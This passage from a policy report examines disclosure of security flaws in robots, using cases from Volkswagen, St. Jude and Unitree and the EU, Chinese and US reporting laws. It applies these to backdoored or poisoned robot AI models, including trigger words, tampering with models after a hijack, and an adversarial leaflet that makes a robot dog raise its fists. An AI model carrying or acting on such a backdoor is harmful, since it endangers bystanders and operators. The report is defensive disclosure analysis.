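On 25 June 2013, seven weeks before the conference, the High Court in London granted Volkswagen an interim injunction against publication. Volkswagen had suggested a shorter version without the chip's secret algorithm. The researchers refused, arguing that people could already get the algorithm from software that had been sold online since 2009. The judge thought the software had a doubtful origin, and weighed academic free speech against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The judge also dismissed the researchers' appeal to responsible disclosure as self-justification.

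The paper finally appeared at the same conference in August 2015, after long negotiations, with one sentence removed.

No cars were recalled during the two-year delay. A full repair would have meant replacing hardware in both the keys and the cars, and Volkswagen instead pointed out that its newer models used a different system. The delay kept the details from thieves who didn't already have them, but owners of existing cars still had the same immobilisers when it ended. Earlier publication would also have given those owners two more years in which to buy a steering lock.

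A stolen car is usually insured, so this case is milder than the Jeep's. It is still a useful precedent for robot models because the first report went to a supplier, much as a report about a poisoned checkpoint might go to the group that trained it. Nine months is generous notice for the chipmaker, but it helps a carmaker only if somebody passes the warning on. A finder who knows of a large integrator should therefore write to that company too.

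The paper was published with only one sentence removed, which suggests that both sides could have agreed to a small cut much earlier. This isn't certain, because by 2015 Volkswagen had been selling newer cars for two more years and may have cared less about the old chip. Either way, a vendor that asks for a delay ought to say what it will do with the time, and Volkswagen doesn't appear to have used the delay to repair the cars it was trying to protect.

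### The St. Jude heart devices, 2016 and 2017

On 25 August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report alleging that attackers could interfere with pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. The security company MedSec had done the research. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and MedSec was to receive part of the profits. Neither company told St. Jude before publication. The shares closed about 5% lower that day.

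The report withheld technical details, so outsiders couldn't easily check it. St. Jude called the allegations false and sued both firms in September. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that some of the evidence was also consistent with a device working normally. In October, consultants hired by Muddy Waters for the lawsuit supported its claims. For more than four months, patients had to decide whether to believe experts with a financial stake in the dispute or the manufacturer, which had a larger one.

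Patients also received conflicting advice. A cardiologist on MedSec's board recommended unplugging the home transmitter, a bedside box that sends readings from the implant to the patient's doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told patients to keep using it. On 9 January 2017 the FDA confirmed that the transmitter had security flaws, and the company, by then part of Abbott, released an update that installed automatically if the transmitter was plugged in and connected. Patients who had followed the cardiologist's advice would have lost the monitoring and missed the update.

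The pacemakers needed a separate repair. On 29 August 2017, a year after the original report, the FDA announced new firmware for about 465,000 of them in the United States. This was legally a recall, but patients kept their implants and went to a clinic, where staff installed the firmware in about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode.

The FDA also published the risks of the update, with rates based on Abbott's experience with earlier updates. The last column applies those rates to all 465,000 devices.

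| What could go wrong during the update | Rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the old firmware returns | 0.161% | 749 |
| The device loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The device stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

Nobody had reported an attack on a patient. A compulsory update might have disabled about 14 pacemakers to prevent attacks that might never have happened. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing the implants and recommended that patients discuss the update with their doctor at the next regular visit. They recommended that patients who depended on their pacemaker get the update somewhere with equipment that could take over if the pacemaker failed.

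If u is the chance that the update does serious harm and a is the chance that it prevents an equally serious attack, a patient should install the update only if a > u. With u at 0.003%, even a small a justifies installing it, particularly because a pacemaker that fails in a clinic is less dangerous than one that fails at home. Software users rarely have to think about u. For a robot with a retrained model, u could easily exceed a, because the new model may make mistakes that the old one didn't, and these can also hurt people.

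Few people defend the short-seller's method, but the flaws were real, and the manufacturer at first denied them. Patients had no neutral party who could quickly determine whether the claim was true and tell them what to do, though the FDA eventually did both.

### Unitree before and after its first public embarrassment

Most robots have no equivalent of a car's registration or a patient's medical record, and the people who find flaws in them have mainly followed the practices of software security. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, the robot-security company Alias Robotics adopted a 90-day disclosure deadline, or less if the vendor releases a fix sooner. Project Zero had already chosen the same deadline for browsers and operating systems.

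The Chinese company Unitree sells four-legged and humanoid robots that researchers can afford, so it has received more public scrutiny than most robot makers. The table compares three disclosures about its robots with two about the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams.

| Robot | First private report | Publication | Repair at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
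| Four Unitree models | May 2025 | 20 September 2025 | None |
| Unitree Go2 | 29 October 2025 | Late February 2026 | Released days earlier, with one edition likely to stay partly unfixed |
| Unitree G1 | Around May 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Cloud service repaired, no confirmed firmware |
| Vision 60 | Not stated | 17 October 2025 | None reported |
| Vision 60 | Not stated | 27 July 2026 | None reported |

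IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes the earliest disclosure. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025 about a flaw that let anyone nearby take complete control of a robot. Unitree stopped answering in July. Makris and Finisterre published the flaw in September, while it was still unfixed, with a demonstration that only restarted the robot. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon.

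In the meantime, owners who read the technical press could follow the advice to keep the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off its Bluetooth. Makris also tried to warn Nottinghamshire police, who were testing an affected robot dog, but they didn't reply. A finder can seldom do more to warn users without the vendor's customer list.

Unitree behaved quite differently a month later. Olivier Laflamme and a colleague reported a flaw in the Go2 robot dog on 29 October, and the company's security staff replied the next day. On 19 November, Unitree opened an official programme for such reports. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes a company trying to regain researchers' trust after the September affair, with too few security staff to do so comfortably. This fits Schneier's view that publicity makes vendors act, but Unitree was also preparing to sell shares to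 the public, which gave it another reason to look reliable.

The Go2 embargo nearly failed on 6 November, eight days after the first contact, when a researcher at a Chinese security lab posted the confidential report on X. Laflamme had given the link only to Unitree, so the report must have leaked from there. The researcher apparently didn't know it was confidential and took the post down on request. The vendor also has to keep the report secret, though discussions of leaks usually focus on finders and the companies that get early notice.

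The last stages took a further three months. Unitree released an update on 24 February 2026, 118 days after the first contact, and the researchers published a few days later. One of the two flaws will probably remain in the edition for universities and developers, because that edition is meant to give its owners deep access. Robot models pose a similar conflict because the openness that lets a laboratory adapt a checkpoint also lets someone tamper with it.

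OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another critical flaw in the Go2, which was published on 24 October 2026 and has no known attacks. It affects versions numbered below the February update.

### The G1 write-up and its three dates

Laflamme next found flaws in the G1, a humanoid robot that weighs about 90 pounds (40 kilograms). Some were in the robot's firmware and others were in Unitree's cloud service, which could give a stranger the key to someone else's robot. Unitree repaired the cloud service in July 2026 and paid Laflamme $5,000. Laflamme published on 27 August. New firmware followed on 1 September, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), though Laflamme hadn't checked that it works.

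The cloud repair made publication much safer because an attacker now needed either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, describes the remaining firmware flaws as harder and slower to fix.

Still, publishing before the firmware was released left owners aware of the danger but unable to look up what to install. The day after publication, The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could not confirm any firmware version as safe. If Laflamme and Unitree knew the firmware was so close, they could have avoided this by waiting five more days.

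When different parts of a product are repaired on different days, the parties should agree beforehand which repair has to come before publication. The reasonable choice is the repair that prevents strangers from attacking the product. A similar arrangement may be possible for a backdoored model in a robot that takes instructions from a server, since the server could refuse some inputs before anyone has retrained the model.

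### Repairs from the centre, and no repair at all

Shark's robot vacuums had a flaw that let someone with one vacuum send commands to others. A researcher known as tokay0 confirmed this on their own two vacuums, then watched one region of the cloud service for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of them from devices that appeared to support the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the company repaired the flaw on its own servers on 20 July 2026. Owners did not have to do anything, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

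This is the best outcome in any of these cases, and it depended on a central service that the company controlled. The same design can do great damage when a company doesn't respond. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) described a talking toy whose answers a researcher could alter remotely. In a test, a reporter's toy said that the reporter's parents had died. The researcher believed an attacker could change every toy in the fleet at once. The company wouldn't answer questions. A toy this small is unlikely to injure anyone physically, but some of its users are children, and a later update can't undo what they have heard.

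INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, has coordinated the disclosure of two sets of flaws in the Vision 60 robot and published both without a reported fix. In *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), it described three flaws, one of them critical, and warned that an attacker could physically damage the robot or its surroundings. Its 2026 advisory, which has the same title, covered three more in a later version of the app that controls the robot. INCIBE reserved a CVE identifier for the 2026 flaws on 23 June and published them 34 days later, on 27 July.

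Under "solution", both advisories say "No solution has been reported at this time." This doesn't prove that Ghost Robotics refused to act, since INCIBE doesn't say how the company replied or when it was told. But the advisories describe what is wrong without giving operators any precautions. For pacemakers, the FDA published almost nothing about the attack and gave patients detailed advice. The FDA's approach is the better model for a machine that can run into somebody.

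One of the 2026 flaws also gave an attacker on the robot's own wireless network access to its emergency stop. An operator relying on that button during an embargo would need a second way to cut the power. Interim limits on a robot's movement are also unreliable if an attacker can change them through the flaw they are meant to contain.

Some makers don't accept vulnerability reports. IOActive (2026) reviewed tests of an exoskeleton, a lawnmower and a window-cleaning robot. The exoskeleton, which a person wears, carried out motor commands without checking who had sent them. Its maker, Hypershell, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". A private deadline puts little pressure on such a company, so the finder's practical choices are to tell a coordinator, a safety regulator or the public.

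### A database of robot flaws

Individual cases can't show how often robot makers repair what people report to them. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacking conference, launched an open database that allows a rough estimate. It collects publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The group's first analysis used records up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these results:

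| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| Robot flaw open to network attack with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaw with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaw judged to have serious physical safety effects | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

For AI software, the share with a confirmed fix was 90%. The method probably exaggerates the gap, because the group counted a fix only when it found evidence of one, and such evidence is easier to find when code is public. A robot maker may repair its firmware without announcing it, or repair a server where outsiders can't see the change. Confirming a fix can be hard even when the finder and the vendor are on good terms, as the G1 case shows.

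The sample isn't random either, because researchers test what they can afford and one careless manufacturer can account for many records. But these biases would have to be very large to explain the whole difference between 50% and 90%, and at least some robots, such as the Vision 60, seem to have gone a long time without a fix.

The count of 81 dangerous flaws is less reliable because it is based on the group's own judgement about what could happen, not on demonstrated attacks or injuries. It would be most useful to know how many of the 81 are among the 128 without a confirmed fix, but the published totals are consistent with any number from none to all 81.

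The group also has commercial ties to VicOne, a company that sells security for cars and robots and helped build the database. The community's entry on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions, describes the group's conference event as organised by "the researchers behind VicOne LAB R7". VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral". A security company benefits if robots look dangerous, which is a reason to check the physical-risk ratings but hardly affects a count of public records.

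VicOne can also assign CVE identifiers. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers "AI systems that directly influence or control physical behavior", including the parts that perceive and decide. A poisoned robot checkpoint seems to fit that description, so a finder might get an identifier from VicOne without having to argue that a trained model counts as a product.

### Warning people about a backdoored robot

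All these cases concern ordinary flaws in software or hardware. The finders could demonstrate the fault whenever they liked, and engineers could see what was wrong once they knew where to look. Both may be impossible with a suspected backdoor, so these cases are a poor guide to how long one would take to confirm or repair.

Product recalls are a useful guide to warning people about a backdoored robot, because bystanders need much the same information whatever causes a robot's arm to swing. If the backdoor is in robots already in use, the integrator can run something close to a car recall. It knows its customers and can write to each of them with the affected models, the danger and what to do that day. When a repaired model is ready, a second notice should explain how to confirm that the robot is running it and how often it failed in testing. Operators could then weigh the repair against the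 risk of waiting, as pacemaker patients did when offered a firmware update.

A public checkpoint has no list of owners, so a recall is feasible only for robots that a known company built with it.

These cases also cannot settle whether early publication leads to injuries. Nobody has publicly linked an injury to the Jeep, St. Jude or Unitree flaws, which may mean that the warnings worked or that few attackers wanted to hurt strangers. But a backdoor could also go off by accident, without an attacker, while the parties are still negotiating.

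Public demonstrations on robots that run VLA models are still rare. VicOne gave one in Taiwan, where a printed leaflet made a robot dog raise its fists instead of making a friendly gesture. The leaflet was an adversarial input, not a backdoor. iThome's June 2026 report on the demonstration, *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, quoted VicOne's chief executive, who argued that no restore button can undo an injury.

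Checking a suspected backdoor can put people at risk, as the Jeep demonstration did. *REP 2006*, Open Robotics' disclosure policy for a widely used set of robot software, forbids testing on working robots without the owner's consent because people could get hurt. A finder should test whether a word or an object triggers the backdoor in simulation, or on a spare robot with nobody in reach.

An attacker can also use an ordinary software flaw to plant a backdoor in a model. Laflamme, quoted by Paganini, said that someone who hijacked a G1 could, among other things, replace or backdoor its onboard AI models and disable its collision detection. Laflamme didn't report doing this, and the models are image-recognition networks, not VLA models. But if someone did alter a model this way, the firmware update that fixed the flaw might leave the altered file in place. After a takeover, the owner would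 also need to restore the model from a trusted copy, and the vendor should tell owners this in its notice about the flaw.

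## What the law requires of vendors and researchers

Most of the disclosure practices described so far are voluntary, but some reporting is now required by law. Since September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to report attacks on their products within 24 hours. China has required vendors to report flaws to the government within two days since 2021. The United States has no comparable general duty for robot makers, but its policies affect the legal risk researchers face when they look for flaws.

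Legislators wrote most of these rules with ordinary software in mind, so it isn't obvious that they cover a backdoor in a model's weights.

### The EU's 24-hour rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It excludes most cars, medical devices and products made exclusively for defence, but covers ordinary warehouse and household robots. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026 and extends to robots already on the market.

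Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A severe incident includes any event that could damage the product's ability to protect important data or functions.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
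|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer files each report on a single platform. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the report goes to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which shares it with its counterparts wherever the product is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and any precautions they can take. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but a CSIRT can warn users itself if the manufacturer is slow. Fines can reach €15 million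 or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm CMS's *AI in every product*, though small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Reporting doesn't end an embargo. The first two reports need only a general description of the flaw, so a manufacturer wouldn't have to reveal a backdoor's trigger. A CSIRT may also delay passing a report to other countries while coordinated disclosure is under way. Still, government offices in several countries may learn about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. In 2023 more than 50 security experts objected to this in a draft of the Act, warning that the reports could leak or that intelligence agencies could misuse them.

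The final report may also be due long before a repair is ready. The 14 days start when a corrective or mitigating measure is available, and a lower speed limit is arguably a mitigating measure. A maker that recommends a lower speed limit on the first day might have to submit its final report two weeks later, while it is still retraining the model.

### Whether the Act covers a backdoor

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code". A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* says computer code can generally mean machine code or source code. A model's weights are neither, since they are numbers that a program reads.

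This matters little once the model is in a robot. The robot is a hardware product, and the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw of the product, whether or not it is in the code. The draft guidance also treats any software a device needs to do its job as part of the device, even if the customer downloads it separately. A backdoored model in a working robot therefore fits the definition fairly well. So does a backdoored model that the manufacturer developed and runs on a server, if the robot can't work without it.

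But the 24-hour deadline applies to a vulnerability only if somebody has exploited it. If someone has planted a backdoor but nobody has used the trigger, it isn't clear that anyone has exploited a flaw in the robot. The rule on severe incidents may fit better, since tampering with the model that controls a robot arm could affect an important function before the trigger appears. If the robot learned its response to the trigger by accident during training, neither rule seems to apply until someone takes advantage of it.

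It can also be hard to tell when the reporting period starts. The Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment gives a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A company that has received a video of a robot arm swerving, but not the trigger that causes it, may need weeks to reach that point. A company could also falsely claim to need that time. As of September, the platform didn't record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so a finder has reason to keep a dated copy of the original report.

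A public checkpoint is harder to classify. CMS describes about 100 models on a large repository that ran malicious code when loaded, but a poisoned checkpoint may contain only weights. Even if a court counted weights as software, the developer might have no duty to report. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that open-source software isn't "placed on the market" if its developer provides it for free and doesn't otherwise make money from it. That would exempt many university groups. An organisation that supports such software for commercial use may have lighter duties as an open-source "steward", and it can't be fined.

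The integrator, the business that builds an AI model into a product and sells it under its own name, has the clearest duties. CMS considers it the manufacturer, whether the model came from a commercial provider or a public repository. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to take care when choosing components and report any vulnerability they find in one to whoever maintains it. An integrator that discovers a backdoor would then have to tell the group that trained the model, which is optional today.

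From the same date, manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for vulnerability reports. They will normally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must deliver security updates separately from new features. Because retraining a model can affect every task, a robot maker may have to argue that separation isn't feasible.

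If researchers have tested a new attack only on their own copy of a model, the Act does not require anyone to report it, because no product on the market is known to have the flaw.

### Machinery law, the AI Act and a standard

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. It requires makers to protect safety-critical "software and data" against accidental or intentional corruption. A model's weights fit the word "data" more easily than "computer code". However, a maker could argue that the model isn't safety-critical if a separate controller limits the robot arm's speed and force.

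Under the Regulation, a maker that learns its machine is dangerous must correct, withdraw or recall it, and inform national authorities immediately. This duty depends on the danger to people, so it can apply to a backdoor that nobody has used yet. The Regulation has no 24-hour rule for vulnerabilities.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which includes a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to death, serious harm to health, or serious damage to property. The fault can be in code or weights, but the harm must already have happened, so a backdoor found before it causes harm would not normally count.

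Article 73 may not apply directly to most robots. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the deadlines for high-risk AI to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. It also changed how the AI Act applies to machines. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), describing the provisional deal in May, expected machines with high-risk AI to come mainly under machinery law instead of both sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Commission must still adopt an act adding the technical duties for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products regulated this way, and Article 73 isn't one of them.

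Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to mentioning robot backdoors. It requires measures against attackers who manipulate a high-risk system's training data or the pretrained components used to build it. If the Commission adds this requirement to machinery law, makers of high-risk robots will have an explicit duty to guard against backdoors, but they may not have to report incidents as they would under the AI Act.

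The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, published in late 2025, is more practical. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) explains that organisations that develop or operate AI systems must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy to meet the standard. Developers also need a plan for models that they can't easily update, and they should treat a major update as a new release for security testing. Both requirements suit a robot model that needs retraining. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure services, but accepts that the standard isn't itself a legal requirement. The standard also isn't meant for purely academic models, so it might not cover a university checkpoint until a company deploys the model.

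### China's two-day rule

China's rules on security vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. They apply within China to hardware and software vendors, network operators, and people who look for flaws or publish them. A vendor that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, including the affected versions and the flaw's technical characteristics. This duty applies to any vulnerability, whereas the EU requires a report only when there has been an attack or a severe incident. The Chinese duty seems to cover a backdoored robot, but whether it covers a checkpoint on its own is about as uncertain as in Europe.

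The ministry passes these reports to a police information centre and the national response team. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had helped Chinese state hackers obtain previously unknown flaws. It cited increased use of such flaws in the rules' first year, but the increase could have other causes. Whether or not Microsoft is right, a foreigner who reports a flaw to a Chinese robot maker should assume that the Chinese government will have the details within two days.

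Finders in China may not publish a flaw before the vendor has released a fix, unless they have assessed the need with the vendor and reported to the authorities. The law sets no deadline after which they may publish anyway, so they can't pressure a slow vendor as Project Zero does. They also may not publish or supply tools made specifically to exploit a flaw, or give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's vendor. A researcher in Shanghai who found a backdoor in an American checkpoint could tell its developer, but not CERT/CC or a European warehouse that used it.

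These restrictions have little practical effect on an American working in the United States, but they bind a co-author in China. It's unclear whether they would stop that co-author from releasing code for a new attack method, since the rules concern flaws in products.

The ministry may also expect more than the rules require. The rules only encourage people who find flaws in others' products to report them to the ministry. But in December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months, reportedly because the company hadn't promptly told it about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the program's maintainers abroad.

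### Legal protection for researchers

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under this law for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers have to test in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make that kind of product safer. The policy doesn't prevent charges under state law or a lawsuit by a company, and the department can change it.

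American copyright law also restricts breaking the digital locks on software. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress renewed an exemption for good-faith security research, which covers computer programs on devices the researcher has lawfully acquired. A robot's owner could use this exemption to extract an encrypted model if the model counts as a "computer program". That question resembles the one about "computer code" in Europe. A checkpoint that anyone can download has no lock, so nobody needs the exemption for it.

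The Librarian of Congress refused a separate exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The Copyright Office thought the main obstacle to this research was that companies could close researchers' accounts, which the law on digital locks doesn't control. A planted backdoor is a security flaw, so the older exemption for security research fits it better. But someone who tests a robot model on its maker's server can still lose access if the maker closes their account.

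Longpre and Appel therefore want AI companies to offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against them without evidence that they broke the company's testing rules. Without one, terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection may deter researchers. Some companies run reward programmes, but these often cover only security flaws, so an unexplained robot movement might not qualify, though a proven backdoor should. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher may need one from the robot maker and another from the company that hosts the model.

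None of this would have helped the researchers in the Volkswagen case, because the English court relied on the law of confidential information. The Cyber Resilience Act gives finders only limited protection. Its section on voluntary reports, which formally applies from December 2027, lets anyone notify a CSIRT or ENISA about a vulnerability without taking on extra obligations. The section doesn't excuse a crime that someone committed while finding the flaw.

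### A Chinese robot in a Belgian warehouse

Suppose a Belgian warehouse runs robot arms from a Chinese maker that has no office or authorised representative in the EU. The maker's largest EU importer is in Germany. In December 2026 an American researcher tests the same kind of arm at home, finds a backdoor in its model and works out the trigger. There is reliable evidence that somebody has already used the trigger at another European site.

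Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker without an EU office reports in the country where its authorised representative is based or, if it has no representative, where its largest importer is based. For example, a maker whose representative is in Germany reports there, even if its warehouse is in Belgium.

| Who | Must tell whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| American finder | Nobody, but should tell the maker, the operator and a CSIRT | No general legal deadline |
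| Chinese maker | German CSIRT and ENISA | Within 24 and 72 hours of becoming aware, then a final report |
| Chinese maker | Chinese industry ministry | Within two days of learning of the flaw |
| Chinese maker | Affected users | After becoming aware, with no fixed number of hours |
| Chinese maker | The model's developer, if that is another company | Immediately under Chinese rules, and also under EU law from December 2027 |
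| German CSIRT | CSIRTs wherever the maker says the arm is available | Without delay, unless it has grounds to wait |
| German importer | The maker, and the authorities if the risk is significant | From December 2027, without undue delay to the maker and immediately to the authorities |
| Belgian operator | Belgian CSIRT | Within 24 hours of a significant incident, if the EU's NIS2 security directive covers the company |

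China's ban on sharing unpublished flaws abroad could complicate the maker's report to Germany. The ban seems aimed at people who find and publish flaws, so it probably doesn't stop a vendor from complying with European law. A cautious company might still ask the ministry first, but the 24-hour deadline leaves little time for an answer.

If there were no evidence that anyone had used the trigger, the maker might not have to report the backdoor to German or other European authorities, but it would still have to tell the Chinese ministry within two days.

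The finder can prevent this by writing to the maker, the warehouse and a European CSIRT on the same day. National CSIRTs already accept such reports under NIS2. The finder could also withhold the trigger from the maker until the maker's engineers are ready to test the model. This limits what the ministry receives at first, but it slows the maker's investigation and may delay the start of the European deadlines.

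The finder is fairly safe legally if they test only their own robot arm. If they tested the warehouse's robots without permission, the American policy wouldn't bind a Belgian prosecutor. Belgium protects researchers who act in good faith and report quickly to its national CSIRT, but they may not publish the flaw without the CSIRT's consent.
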